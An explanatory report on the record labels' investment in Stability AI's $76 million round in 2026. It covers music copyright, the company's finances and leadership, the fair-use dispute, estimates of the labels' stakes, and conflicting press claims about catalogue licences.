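# Sony, Warner and Universal's investment in Stability AI's $76 million funding round

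## Who are the companies, and how did Stability AI come to music?

Stability AI is a generative AI company that was founded in London in 2019 and became known for its image generator, Stable Diffusion. On 25 August 2026 it announced a $76 million funding round whose investors included Universal Music Group, Sony Music Group and Warner Music Group. These are the world's three largest recorded-music companies, known in the music trade as the majors. All three have sued other AI companies for training on their recordings without permission. Stability AI has argued since at least 2023 that US law allows it to train AI models on copyrighted work without asking the owners.

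### Music rights and AI training

A recorded song has two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the music and words, and usually belongs to the songwriter or a music publisher. The other covers the sound recording, meaning one particular performance of that composition, and usually belongs to a record label. A cover version uses the same composition but is a new sound recording, often with a different owner.

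The majors' main asset is their catalogues of sound recordings, but each also has a publishing business that holds rights in compositions. An AI company that wants to use a commercial song with permission generally has to license both the recording and the composition, often from different owners. The majors can therefore sue over either. In June 2024 they sued the music generator companies Suno and Udio over their recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI is developing a legit ‘opt in’ artist marketplace*. Two years later the publishing arms of Sony and Warner sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic in multi-billion dollar lawsuit* (2026).

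A music generator is an AI model that produces audio from a text prompt or from other audio. Stability AI's tools make instrumental tracks or short clips from written instructions, and the company plans an update that will let users hum a melody or beatbox a drum pattern as a guide, according to 24matins' *Stability AI se relance dans la musique avec Sean Parker aux manettes* (2026). Developers train such a model on a large number of recordings, typically with text describing each one. In one widespread method, diffusion, from which Stable Diffusion takes its name, they add random noise to each example and adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until it becomes good at removing the noise. The finished model can then start with pure noise and, guided by a prompt, produce new audio. Its output depends heavily on the training recordings, so developers want many of them, of good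 quality and in many styles. Training also requires copying the recordings, which copyright law reserves to the owner unless an exception applies.

A training licence is the owner's permission to use its works to train a model. It normally settles which works the developer may use, for what purpose and for how long, and what the owner receives in return. A shareholding is part ownership of the company. It brings the company cash but no right to copy recordings, and the shareholder profits only if the company pays dividends or its shares rise in value. A label can license its catalogue to a company without owning shares in it, or own shares without granting a licence. Press coverage has sometimes confused the two. 24matins reported that the labels had invested the whole $76 million and licensed their catalogues as part of the same deal, but Stability AI (2026) named eleven investors in its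 announcement of the round and did not mention any such licences.

### Stable Diffusion and the fall of Emad Mostaque

Emad Mostaque worked at hedge funds and on cryptocurrency projects before co-founding Stability AI, Fortune (2024) reported when he left the company. The fullest account of his time there is *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024), which draws on hundreds of pages of documents and interviews with 20 investors, former employees and other founders. It describes a London office above a fried chicken shop and Mostaque raising money from family, friends and anyone who would listen. The company was already behind on its bills with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rented it the computing power to train models.

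Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. According to Sifted, Stability AI had helped to fund it. It turned a written description into a picture, as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 did, but anyone could download it and run it for free. By October, more than 200,000 developers had downloaded or licensed it, and DreamStudio, Stability AI's paid application built on it, had over a million registered users. Those figures come from Wilson Sonsini (2022), the law firm that advised the company on its next funding round.

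That round came together in weeks. About ten days after the first test release, an employee of Coatue, a New York hedge fund, wrote to Mostaque. Within another ten days, Mostaque was telling people he had an offer. Coatue at first agreed to invest $50 million at a valuation of $500 million. The venture capital firm Lightspeed then joined, and the round closed on 19 September at $101 million, valuing the company at $1 billion. Smaller investors had valued it at $100 million weeks before. Stability AI announced the round on 17 October 2022 with a party in San Francisco, which Coatue partly paid for.

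Stability AI's business did not grow to match its new funding. One former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that the company long gave its models away and looked for revenue elsewhere. It tried several kinds of paid products and services in turn. Meanwhile, its computing costs rose. An internal forecast from October 2023, which Forbes obtained and Data Center Dynamics summarised, put the year's spending on computing at $99 million. It also showed the company underpaying AWS by $1 million for July, not paying the $7 million due for August, and owing further sums to Google Cloud and CoreWeave, another cloud provider. Unlike OpenAI, which had Microsoft's backing, and Anthropic, which had Amazon's and Google's, Stability AI had no such investor to cover its computing costs.

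Stability AI's relations with its investors deteriorated early. By the end of January 2023, Coatue's representative on the board had told the company to find a new chief executive, according to one person familiar with the matter. The company tried to raise more money, at a valuation that Bloomberg put at about $4 billion, but failed. Mostaque disputes that there were any formal talks about a valuation. In June 2023, Forbes published allegations that he had exaggerated his credentials and the company's partnerships, which he denied. Lightspeed then found that recent cash figures did not match what it had heard earlier. That autumn, Coatue gave up its board seat and Lightspeed its right to attend as an observer. On 24 October, Coatue sent a letter demanding that Mostaque resign and the company look for a buyer.

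Mostaque held most of the votes and stayed for another five months. He resigned on 23 March 2024, saying he wanted to work on decentralised AI. The Next Web's *Stability AI raises $76mn from Universal, Warner, Sony Music and EA* reports that the board pushed him out, but Mostaque told Mathews and Garfinkle that there was no mechanism for removing him. Both accounts are consistent with him resigning under long pressure. Two executives, Shan Shan Wong and Christian Laforte, ran the company in the interim, and it began to lay off staff.

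### The rescue of June 2024

In the first quarter of 2024 Stability AI had revenue of less than $5 million and lost more than $30 million. It owed cloud providers nearly $100 million. The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding* takes these figures from The Information, a technology news site, and adds that about 170 employees remained.

On 25 June 2024, Stability AI announced new funding and the appointment of Prem Akkaraju as chief executive and Sean Parker as executive chairman. It called the investment "significant" but gave no figure. Complete Music Update's *Stability AI raises new finance, appoints Sean Parker as Chair* (2024) gives the reported amount as $80 million, from a group that included Parker, Akkaraju, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investment firms Greycroft, Sound Ventures and Lightspeed. The creditors' part in the rescue was larger, at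 least on paper. According to The Information, cloud providers and other suppliers agreed to forgive about $100 million in debt and release the company from $300 million in future commitments. Without that agreement, existing debts could have used up all the new funding.

Some of the investors who had fallen out with Mostaque returned to the board. By September 2024 Coatue's chief operating officer was a director again, alongside Parker, the film director James Cameron and a founder of Greycroft (Stability AI, 2024). In December Akkaraju said at a conference that the company had "a clean balance sheet, no debt, nothing" and "triple digit growth" (Fortune, 2024). He would not disclose revenue, and the company could still be small after triple-digit growth from less than $5 million a quarter.

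Parker's history with the record industry is longer than Stability AI's. In 1999 he co-founded Napster, a file-sharing service that millions of people used to copy songs from one another's computers without paying, until the labels' lawsuits closed it in 2001. He went on to be Facebook's first president and later invested in Spotify, which pays labels for the music it streams, while he was at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. Parker presents this history as a story of reform. He says the music industry first saw him as an "outlaw renegade", as quoted in The Information's *Sean Parker Spreads the Gospel of AI Music*. According to 24matins, he has conceded that asking forgiveness after the fact did not go well the first time, and he promises to work within the rules at Stability AI. This account suits his interests, because his company needs the labels' catalogues. But he does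 have experience of both approaches, since Napster collapsed after fighting the copyright owners and Spotify grew while making deals with them.

Akkaraju came from film, where he had run Weta Digital, the New Zealand visual effects company behind *Avatar* and *The Lord of the Rings*. While he was there, Weta sold its software and technology group to Unity, a maker of game-development tools, for $1.625 billion. The AI Conference's *Prem Akkaraju*, a flattering speaker's biography, also describes his earlier career as chief content officer of SFX Entertainment, a promoter of electronic dance music events that he helped take public at a valuation of $1 billion. He and Parker then founded Screening Room, which developed a secure system for delivering feature films. So they had been in business together well before they took over Stability AI, and Akkaraju knew the live music business, though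 not the business of owning and licensing recordings.

When they arrived, they talked about visual media rather than music. PYMNTS's *Stability AI Secures ‘Significant’ Investment, Names CEO, Executive Chairman* reports the announcement, in which Akkaraju called the company "the backbone of the visual AI ecosystem" and spoke of bringing generative AI together with studio content. When Cameron joined the board three months later, Akkaraju said the company's mission was to transform visual media, and the release gave its music product one sentence in the company description at the end. International Finance describes 2024 in similar terms, saying the technology needed "a Hollywood finish". By August 2026 the company listed music first among its markets, ahead of gaming and entertainment. In October Parker presented it as a company that would make standard tools for professional musicians.

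### Stable Audio and the fair-use claim

A team led by Ed Newton-Rex, a British composer, built Stable Audio, the music product that the new owners took over. Newton-Rex had founded Jukedeck, one of the first companies to generate music with AI, in 2010 and sold it to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2019. He joined Stability AI in 2022 and became its vice-president of audio. His team launched Stable Audio in September 2023 to produce music and sounds from text prompts. The team trained it on licensed music and shared the revenue with the rights holders.

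The image side of the company worked differently. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), a notice of 30 August, requested comments on the use of copyrighted works to train AI. In a 23-page public reply that autumn, Stability AI said on the first page that AI development is an "acceptable, transformative, and socially-beneficial use of existing content" protected by fair use.

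Fair use is the US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Farella Braun + Martel's *Growing Momentum for AI’s Fair Use Defense* lists the four factors judges weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. If training is fair use, an AI company in the United States doesn't need a licence to train on copyrighted work, though it may still buy one by choice or as a precaution.

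Newton-Rex resigned in November 2023 over that reply. His legal argument rested on the fourth factor: generative models can produce works that compete with the ones they learned from, so he could not see how training them could count as fair use. He added that the practice was wrong whatever the law allowed, because creators depend on copyright for their living and companies worth billions were using their work to build a possible replacement for them. He told the BBC, in *AI chief quits over 'exploitative' copyright row*, that any AI developer who used creative work without consent was exploiting it. He said he was proud of Stable Audio, and he thought his colleagues took a more nuanced view than some competitors did. According to his King's College London biography, in 2024 he founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies for how they obtain their training data.

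His departure exposed a continuing split between the company's practice and its legal position. It licensed the data for its music model while claiming that it had no legal need to license anything. It has since put much more public emphasis on licensing. In the August 2026 announcement, it describes Stable Audio 3.0, its current family of music models, as "trained on fully licensed data". Akkaraju was less categorical about the company's training data in July 2025, when he told the Financial Times that it used "free-to-use data, as well as some bespoke license deals". He was talking mainly about images, and he did not define "free-to-use". Images that anyone can view online can still be under copyright. In the same interview, he agreed that artists should receive compensation and said that the company was working on a marketplace where they could opt in to training.

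Stability AI has not withdrawn the fair-use claim. On 12 October 2026, seven weeks after announcing the majors' investment, it asked a federal court in California to dismiss a suit by EVOX Productions, which owns car photographs. It argued that training a general-purpose image model on such photographs was fair use as a matter of law. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) summarises the filing. The court has yet to rule. The company can maintain this position and still buy music licences, since a firm may pay for material it believes it could use without a licence, either to avoid a lawsuit or to win partners. Dropping the defence would also be costly while image owners are suing.

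A ruling that training on copyrighted images is fair use would also help any company that wanted to train on recordings without a licence. The record industry opposes that view of fair use. In September 2026 a US appeals court rejected the fair-use defence of an AI company that had copied protected material to assemble its training data. The trade bodies of the American labels and music publishers supported the winner, the information company Thomson Reuters, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). The majors therefore own shares in Stability AI while their own trade body is fighting in court against the reading of copyright law that Stability's lawyers are defending.

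## What was announced, and how much did the labels put in?

Stability AI announced on Tuesday, 25 August 2026, in a release from Los Angeles, that it had raised $76 million in a Series B, a sale of new shares that usually follows a company's first large round. Corbin Bolies reported the news first, in Variety, according to The Next Web. Stability AI named eleven investors but did not say how much any of them paid. The three labels together therefore put in less than $76 million, and the company has published nothing that would narrow the figure further.

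### The eleven investors

Six of the eleven investors were new shareholders: Universal, Sony, Warner, the games publisher Electronic Arts (EA), the chipmaker AMD's investment arm AMD Ventures, and the investment firm Pacific Alliance Ventures. The other five had also invested in the previous round: Coatue, Greycroft, the investment firm Kadmos Capital, Sean Parker and Eric Schmidt.

The release also names earlier backers, without listing them as investors in this round, including Lightspeed, James Cameron, the television producer Mark Burnett, the talent agent Patrick Whitesell, Prem Akkaraju and the British advertising group WPP. *Stability AI seeks to steady ship with fresh fundraise from WPP* (Nicol-Schwarz, 2025) reported that WPP had invested an undisclosed sum in March 2025 and planned to use Stability AI's image, video and audio models.

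Several of the new shareholders are strategic investors, meaning they also have a business interest in Stability AI as a customer, supplier or partner. Universal and Warner had announced partnerships with the company in October and November 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal, Sony, Warner join $76M funding round in Stability AI*. EA had a deal with the company to build models on its own catalogue. The Next Web found no comparable partnership for Sony. It also considered the timing of EA's investment odd. Three weeks earlier, a Saudi-led consortium had taken the publisher private in the largest leveraged buyout (a takeover paid for partly with borrowed money) ever completed, which left EA with substantial debt.

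Stability AI may be the first AI company in which all three majors bought shares directly in the same round, according to Paine's report for the trade magazine Music Week, *Stability AI secures $76m in new funding with all three majors*. Paine reports this as a belief without saying whose it is. The claim is fairly narrow, since it would still hold if the three had bought into another AI company at different times or through a fund.

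Stability AI said it would use the money to develop its products for creative production, deepen its applied research and expand its professional services arm, which does paid work for clients. It did not say how it would divide the $76 million among them. It also did not reserve any of the money for music, so the labels may also be paying for tools for games and film.

### Mistakes in later reports

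The labels invested only part of the $76 million, since eight other investors also contributed to the round. Some later reports overstated the labels' share. 24matins, for example, reported that they had invested the full amount.

*Sony, Universal and Warner invest in Stability AI* (Kitson, 2026), published ten days after the announcement, said the three labels "are leading" the round. A lead investor negotiates the price and main terms with the company, usually puts in one of the largest sums and often takes a board seat. The other investors generally accept the terms it has agreed. Stability AI did not name a lead investor, and neither did its law firm, Morrison Foerster, in *MoFo Advises Stability AI on $76 Million Series B Funding Round*. Music Business Worldwide wrote only that the majors had joined the round. Coatue is a more likely lead than any of the labels, because its co-founder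 Thomas Laffont joined the board at the same time. But that is a guess, since Coatue already had a director on the board in 2024.

Kitson also counted WPP as an investor in the round, although the release lists it only as an earlier backer. The article credits Emerce, a Dutch trade site, so the mistakes may have started there. They are understandable, because the release features the labels most prominently and Morrison Foerster's notice mentions only the six new investors. Someone who read only the notice could reasonably conclude that those six had supplied all the money.

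The date can also cause confusion because the press covered the round again in early October. 24matins published an article about Parker and the company's move into music on 4 October, and The Information also ran a profile of him. The 24matins article correctly dates the funding to late August, but someone who first read about the $76 million there could mistake it for a new deal or a second investment by the labels.

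### What the $232 million includes

According to the release, the company had raised $232 million in total since Akkaraju took over in June 2024. The money came from two equity rounds, in which investors bought shares, and an unstated amount of convertible notes. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, usually at the next funding round and often at a lower price than new investors pay.

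Subtracting the Series B leaves $156 million raised earlier in Akkaraju's tenure. Stability AI has not published a breakdown, but that sum must include the June 2024 rescue, which the press put at $80 million. That figure seems to have come from people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, based on National Technology News' *UK generative AI firm Stability AI ‘raises $80m’ in funding*. If that figure is right, roughly $76 million came from the convertible notes and any other funding. The match with the size of the Series B is a coincidence.

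The $80 million may not have arrived all at once. Nicol-Schwarz cited earlier reports that Stability AI had raised $50 million from Lightspeed, Parker, Schmidt and others in July 2024 and was looking for another $30 million. Forge's *Stability AI stock*, a page on a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists an $82.52 million round dated 5 March 2025, with the rescue investors and WPP among the buyers. These accounts are consistent if the round was meant to raise about $80 million, the first $50 million came in during the summer of 2024, and WPP and others supplied the rest by the following March. Subtracting the two equity rounds from the $232 million leaves $76 million, or $73.5 million using Forge's figure. Either way, about a third of the total came from outside those rounds, presumably through the notes.

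The $232 million excludes money raised before June 2024, such as the $101 million round of 2022. The company profile in Forge's *Stability AI IPO* lists $173.8 million in funding over three rounds up to November 2023, with the chipmaker Intel among the investors. Adding the two figures would give about $406 million since the company was founded. A summary of TechCrunch's coverage on Forge's site is therefore wrong to call $232 million the company's total funding without mentioning the starting date.

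### What share of the company could the labels own?

An investor's percentage stake is usually calculated by dividing the amount invested by the post-money valuation, which is the value assigned to the whole company just after the round, including the new money. Stability AI published neither the amount the labels invested nor the valuation.

If the three majors together invested $30 million, they would own 10% of the company at a post-money valuation of $300 million, or 5% at $600 million. The table below also shows smaller and larger investments, and includes Forge's valuation estimate of $493 million. All the investment amounts are hypothetical.

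| Combined investment by the majors | Share at $300 million | Share at $493 million | Share at $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| $30 million | 10% | 6.1% | 5% |
| $60 million | 20% | 12.2% | 10% |

If all eleven investors had paid the same amount, the majors would together have put in about $21 million and own roughly 4% at Forge's valuation. But investors in the same round often put in very different sums, and a music company might want a small stake for business reasons while an investment fund wants a large one.

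Forge bases its valuations on certificates of incorporation, in which American companies set out their classes of shares, how many of each they may issue and the holders' rights. It lists 1,281,753 Series B shares at $59.29 each, which comes to almost exactly $76 million, and gives a post-money valuation of $493.19 million. The round would then represent about 15.4% of the company. The majors' combined stake from the round would have to be smaller, because eight other investors also took part.

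The same page lists the previous round at $26.06 a share, with a post-money valuation of $155.23 million. On these figures, the labels and the other new investors paid more than twice as much per share as the investors in the rescue. They still invested at about half the 2022 valuation of $1 billion.

The estimate deserves some caution. In late October 2026, Forge still listed Emad Mostaque as chief executive, more than two and a half years after he resigned. That mistake does not affect the share data, but it suggests that nobody had checked the page carefully. Also, a certificate states how many shares a company may issue, which can be more than it has issued. If Forge counted unissued shares, its valuation is too high and the Series B investors hold somewhat more than 15.4% of the company.

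Forge also gives a strange date for the Series B, 25 September 2025, which is eleven months before the announcement. It could be an error. But companies often sell shares in one round to different investors over several months, and the date may be when Stability AI created the Series B shares or sold the first of them. In that case, the company may have set the price before it announced its partnerships with Universal and Warner, and may have received some of the $76 million long before August 2026. Stability AI gave no closing date in its release.

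### What kind of shares did they buy?

Stability AI has not described the class of shares that the labels received. Forge lists the Series B as having a non-participating "1.0x" liquidation preference, a common form of protection for start-up investors. If someone buys the company, the holders can either take back what they paid, ahead of ordinary shareholders, or give up that right and take their percentage of the sale price.

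The preference would protect the labels if Stability AI did moderately badly, but they could still lose money if it collapsed. The following examples assume the hypothetical $30 million investment at Forge's valuation and ignore debts, fees and later funding rounds. If Stability AI sold for $200 million, the labels would take back their $30 million, because 6.1% of the price would be only about $12 million. If it sold for $1 billion, they would take their percentage instead, worth about $61 million. A sale for $100 million would not cover the two recent rounds' combined claims of $158.5 million. The labels would then recover about $19 million, assuming that the two rounds rank equally, as Forge's listing suggests.

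It is also unclear whether the labels paid entirely in cash. Stability AI described the $76 million as "new capital", which most naturally means that all eleven investors paid money for their shares. But a company can also give a partner shares partly in return for something else, and Stability AI has not said whether the labels' shares were tied to any licence or partnership.

### The board and the labels' influence

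The release names five directors: Laffont, Cameron, Parker, Akkaraju and Dana Settle, a co-founder of Greycroft. Stability AI did not describe any of them as representing Universal, Sony or Warner. All five have ties to investors who preceded the labels. Parker, Cameron and Akkaraju own shares, and Settle and Laffont come from firms that do. Coatue's chief operating officer was a director in September 2024 but is not on the list, so Laffont may have taken over Coatue's seat.

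The earlier investors also seem to have a much larger stake. The 2024 deal would bring "new leadership and control" to the company, according to *Sean Parker and Prem Akkaraju Represented by MTO Corporate Team* (2024), a notice from Munger, Tolles & Olson, the law firm that acted for the two men. Forge's figures are consistent with that. They imply that investors in the previous round bought about 53% of the company, and that those shares made up about 38% after the Series B. That stake is more than twice the size of the one sold in the entire Series B, some of which went to the same investors. Shareholdings do not always match voting power, but on these numbers the three labels could not outvote the earlier group even together.

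Contracts can give even small shareholders a good deal of influence, for example through a veto over a sale of the company or the creation of a new class of shares. A class of shareholders often holds a veto collectively, in which case the labels' power would depend on how much of the Series B they bought. Investors may also negotiate information rights, typically to regular accounts and budgets, or the right to send an observer to board meetings. Lightspeed had an observer at Stability AI until the autumn of 2023. Stability AI has not disclosed whether any of the labels has rights like these.

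Stability AI has not said whether the deals include exclusivity clauses either. An exclusivity clause could stop Stability AI from offering certain tools to other record companies, or stop a label from working with a rival music generator. It might be in a partnership agreement instead of the investment contract, and each label could have negotiated different terms. A label with 2% of the shares and such a clause could have more influence over Stability AI than one with 5% and no special rights.

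The labels may eventually disclose a figure in their accounts. Universal and Warner are listed companies, and Sony Music Group belongs to one, but large companies commonly group small investments together. Universal Music Group (2026) opened its third-quarter results, published on 29 October, with faster subscription growth, wider margins and the contribution of Downtown, a music services business. A larger stake would be harder to leave out, because under both international and American accounting rules, a company that holds 20% of another's votes normally has to report its share of that company's profits or losses. If Forge's valuation is roughly right, none of the majors could have reached 20% through this round.

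## What have the labels agreed to license to Stability AI?

Universal and Warner have each announced that they are developing music tools with Stability AI. Neither announcement includes permission to train a model on the label's catalogue. Sony had announced no partnership when it bought its shares. Some press reports nonetheless describe these deals as catalogue licences, but disagree about which labels granted them and when.

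### Developing tools, training models and releasing music

Part of the confusion is over the word "licensing", which journalists use for several different agreements between labels and AI companies.

In a development agreement, a label and an AI company work on a product together. The label might have producers and songwriters test early versions and explain what they need in a studio. The AI company can do all this with a model it has already trained on other people's music.

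A training licence covers the label's own recordings, but it does not automatically settle what users may do with the model's output.

A release licence, which lets users publish what they make, matters most when they start from existing songs. If a fan remixes a hit, the new track contains parts of the old recording and the old composition, so the fan generally needs permission from the owners of both to publish it. A producer who asks a model for an original bass line usually needs no such permission, unless the result is too similar to an existing song.

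Companies can combine these permissions in different ways. For example, Universal's agreement with Udio provides for a model trained on licensed music but keeps users from exporting what they make (Jenkins, 2025, *Copyright’s witching hour strikes as Universal Music Group announce licensing agreements*).

### Universal's alliance

Universal and Stability AI announced a "strategic alliance" on 30 October 2025. They said in a joint release (Stability AI, 2025) that Stability's research and product teams would work with Universal and its artists on professional tools for making music. The teams would study what artists need and how they adopt the technology, and would explore new ways of recording and composing. Feedback from artists would guide the work. The companies did not say how many artists would take part, who would choose them, or whether the artists could block a feature.

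They said the tools would use "responsibly trained generative AI", a phrase they did not define and which has no settled legal meaning. They also promised "fully licensed, commercially safe" tools, which is a firmer commitment because it implies that someone gave permission for all the training material. But in the same release, Stability AI described its existing Stable Audio models as "trained exclusively on licensed data", so a tool built on those models could be fully licensed in this sense without any Universal recordings in its training set.

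Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, said the company would only consider AI products whose models had been "trained responsibly", but he did not offer any music for training. The release also contains no payment terms or end date.

Universal had been much more explicit a day earlier, when it settled its lawsuit against Udio. According to *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*, an analysis by the American law firm Manatt, Universal licensed both recordings and publishing rights for Udio's new subscription service. If Universal had also licensed its catalogue to Stability AI, it would probably have said so in Thursday's announcement, as it had for Udio on Wednesday. The lawsuit may explain part of the difference between the deals, because Udio needed permission to stay in business on agreed terms, whereas Universal, as Manatt points out, had no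 case pending against Stability AI.

In its annual results, published in March 2026, Universal Music Group listed its deals with Udio and Klay Vision, a start-up building an interactive music service, as "agreements with AI platforms". It listed Stability AI separately, under "strategic alliances" to develop professional tools, together with Splice, which supplies musicians with sounds and samples.

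Universal's alliance with Splice shows some of what a tools partnership can involve. Sound On Sound, a music production magazine, reported that the partners would explore AI-powered virtual instruments and ways for Universal's artists to bring their own sounds into Splice's AI tools. A similar product from Stability AI might let a producer load an unfinished track and generate a string part to fit it. The producer would supply the music for that job, and Universal would not have to hand over its catalogue.

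### Warner's partnership

Warner followed on 19 November 2025, announcing a "collaborative effort" with Stability AI. The release, again published by Stability AI (2025), describes professional tools that artists, songwriters and producers could use to experiment, compose and produce with "ethically trained models". As with Universal, the companies said they would work directly with artists to learn how they use the technology. They repeated Stability's statement about its existing audio models but did not promise that the new tools would be "fully licensed".

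Warner and Stability AI also mentioned "opening new pathways for revenue", but did not say where the revenue would come from or how they would divide it. Carletta Higginson, Warner's chief digital officer, said the companies were "laying the groundwork" for an ethical music ecosystem. That sounds as if their cooperation is at an early stage, with the commercial terms still to come.

Warner's management has at times described the partnership more broadly. A summary of Warner's 2025 financial year results by AllMind AI, a financial information service, listed Stability AI with Udio and Klay among the early deals in an "AI licensing strategy" under which Warner would insist on licensed models, payment tied to usage and a right for artists to opt in. The summary does not show that Warner obtained all of these terms from Stability AI, and it may have grouped every recent AI deal under one heading.

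In a September 2026 staff note, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, wrote that revenue from music creation would grow as partners launched "AI-powered fan-engagement tiers and platforms", on which fans could remix music they know. He named Spotify, Udio, Klay and Stability as examples, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). A remix service would need permission to use Warner's recordings and compositions, which goes well beyond testing studio tools.

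If Kyncl meant this literally, Warner either has a wider agreement with Stability AI or expects to sign one. But he was describing four companies in one sentence, and the description fits the other three better. Two weeks earlier, Stability AI had presented itself in the funding announcement as a maker of products for professional creatives. Even so, the note is the best public hint from a label that the relationship could lead to a catalogue licence.

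### Sony's missing partnership

In the August 2026 announcement, Stability AI named three of the new investors as existing strategic partners: Electronic Arts, Universal and Warner. A longer version of the release, distributed through a news wire, adds WPP "and others" as partners. Sony appears only among the financial backers. "And others" could include Sony, but Stability AI would probably have named Sony as a partner if it were one, since it had reason to advertise the partnership and had already put Sony's name directly under the headline. SiliconANGLE's *Major record labels, AMD back $76M round for Stability AI* (2026) also identified only two of the labels, Universal and Warner, as partners.

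Sony is open to some training licences. In November 2025 its record company and publishing arm signed with Klay, as did their counterparts at Universal and Warner, according to AP's *Warner, Universal and Sony sign AI licensing deal with Klay* (2025). Sony may have a private agreement with Stability AI, or may have bought shares intending to negotiate one later. Or it may only have wanted a stake in a company that its two main competitors were already working with.

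### The reports of a catalogue licence

The French site 24matins made the clearest claim of a licence, reporting on 4 October 2026 that all three labels had licensed their catalogues as part of the August investment ("dans le cadre de cet accord"). It gave no source.

One possible source is The Information's profile of Sean Parker, published about two days earlier. 24matins paraphrases Parker's thoughts on Napster and Stability AI without saying where he expressed them, so the paraphrase probably comes from someone else's interview. A claim from Parker would deserve some weight, given his position at the company. But 24matins does not mention the profile, and the connection between the two articles is a guess based on their dates and subject.

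In the French article's summary, the claim also appears in the same sentence as the mistaken figure for the labels' investment. A writer condensing a long article could easily have merged three separate facts: the labels bought shares, two of them had partnerships, and Stability AI trains its music models on licensed data.

Similar claims had circulated for almost a year. On the day of the Universal alliance, Music Business Worldwide's *UMG strikes strategic alliance with Stability AI* reported that the partners would build software "trained on licensed music catalogs". That wording is not from the release and does not specify whose catalogues. A day later, Jenkins called both of Universal's new deals licensing agreements in the headline of a post on a copyright law blog, but the post itself describes only the development of tools with Stability AI. Music Business Worldwide's August 2026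 coverage of the funding round reviewed both partnerships without mentioning a catalogue licence.

Interspace Music's *Stability AI Secures $76 Million Series B With All Three Majors* went further, reporting that Stability AI had signed "licensing agreements" with Universal, Warner and Electronic Arts about a year before the round, to build models using each company's catalogue and intellectual property. The Next Web used very similar words on the day of the announcement, but only about Electronic Arts. Both articles may have drawn on the same earlier report, which one of them stretched or narrowed. Stability AI had earlier described the Electronic Arts deal differently, in the Universal release, as an agreement to develop models, tools and workflows for Electronic Arts' artists and designers.

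Sacra's *Stability AI Building Licensed Music Infrastructure*, a page of private-company research for investors, goes further than earlier accounts. It concludes that the two alliances give Stability AI "broad catalog coverage across recorded music and publishing", but its only evidence is the alliances themselves. It also dates Warner's announcement to December 2025, a month after it was made.

These reports only weakly support each other. Interspace Music dates the licences to 2025 and leaves Sony out, whereas 24matins includes Sony and describes the licences as part of the 2026 investment. If both were right, Universal and Warner would have licensed their catalogues twice.

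Some evidence suggests that the companies at least discussed a licence. *Record Labels Back AI-Music Startup*, an article about Klay, reports that the labels pushed for payment per play in talks with AI companies, including Stability AI. Commercial contracts are also usually confidential, and a label might allow a small experiment with its recordings without announcing it.

A general licence would be harder to keep quiet, and Stability AI would have little reason to try. It advertises its music models as licensed, and permission from the largest record company in the world would be strong evidence for that claim. The labels also announce such deals. Semafor's *Major music studios strike licensing deals with AI firms* (2025) reported that, one day after Warner's announcement with Stability AI, all three majors announced that they had licensed their music to Klay as training material. When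 Prem Akkaraju explained in August 2026 what the new investors brought besides money, he listed "expertise, credibility, and direct connection to artists" but did not mention their catalogues.

It is therefore likely that none of the majors had granted Stability AI a general training licence when they invested. One of them could have done so in the following weeks, but an unsourced sentence in 24matins is weak evidence of that.

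### What a full training licence would have to settle

A training licence for music is a complicated contract, and the companies have published almost none of what it would need to contain.

A license would first have to specify the works and the rights it covers. Klay signed six agreements to cover the three majors, one with each record company and one with each publishing arm, according to Music In Africa's *KLAY Vision secures AI licensing deals with major music companies*. Even these agreements leave gaps, because a song often has several writers with different publishers. A developer might have Universal's permission for a recording and still need another publisher's permission for part of the composition. Jenkins adds that collecting societies, which manage rights on behalf of many songwriters, would also have to be involved. Neither Universal nor Warner has said whether its work with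 Stability AI covers its record labels, its publishing business or both.

The contract would also need a rule on artists' consent. Depending on the performer's contract, a label that owns a recording can often license it without asking, so an opt-in rule is usually a concession by the label. The rule can apply to only some uses, since a singer might accept training on her recordings but refuse to let users imitate her voice. Manatt notes that the people who made a recording may disagree, which raises the question of whether one refusal is enough to exclude it. Universal and Warner have promised artists a part in designing Stability AI's tools, but neither promised in its announcement that artists could decide whether a model trains on their work.

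One form of payment is a lump sum, where the AI company pays an agreed amount for access to the catalogue, regardless of how well its product does. The label gets a predictable income, but it then has to divide the money among thousands of artists with no record of how much each artist's music contributed to the product.

Payment by use depends on how much people use the product or pay for it. Kyncl favours flexible deals based on consumption, according to Barchart's *5 Must-Read Analyst Questions From Warner Music Group’s Q4 Earnings Call*. Suppose a tool costs $10 a month and a label can choose between $2 million a year and 20% of subscription revenue. The revenue share would be worth $24 a year per subscriber, so it would exceed the fixed payment above about 83,000 subscribers. Usage is also harder to define for a studio tool than for a streaming service. A producer might generate 200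 drum patterns and have a hit with one, and the contract would have to say whether the label earns money from the subscription, the 200 patterns or the hit.

A more ambitious method is to trace which training recordings influenced a particular output and pay their owners accordingly. This is difficult because training blends the effects of all the recordings into the same parameters, without a record of which ones influenced which output. Developers can compare the output with the training recordings and pay for the closest matches, but two tracks can sound alike without one having influenced the other. They can also estimate how the output would have changed if a recording had been missing from the training set. An exact calculation would be impractical because it would require retraining the model without each recording in turn.

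Universal said in its release with Stability AI that it was committed to AI products with "accurate attribution", which it presented as a general policy rather than a feature of the planned tools. Nash mentioned "results and rewards", and Warner mentioned new pathways for revenue, but no payment method is public for either partnership.

Whatever the method, the label and its artists would need a way to check the figures. Manatt asks when artists would be paid, how an audit would work and whether artists would learn how often the AI company used their music. It also asks whether the income would count towards recoupment, in which a label keeps an artist's royalties until it has recovered what it advanced. If it did, an artist who still owed the label $100,000 could be credited with $5,000 of AI income and receive no cash. The partners have not publicly addressed any of these questions.

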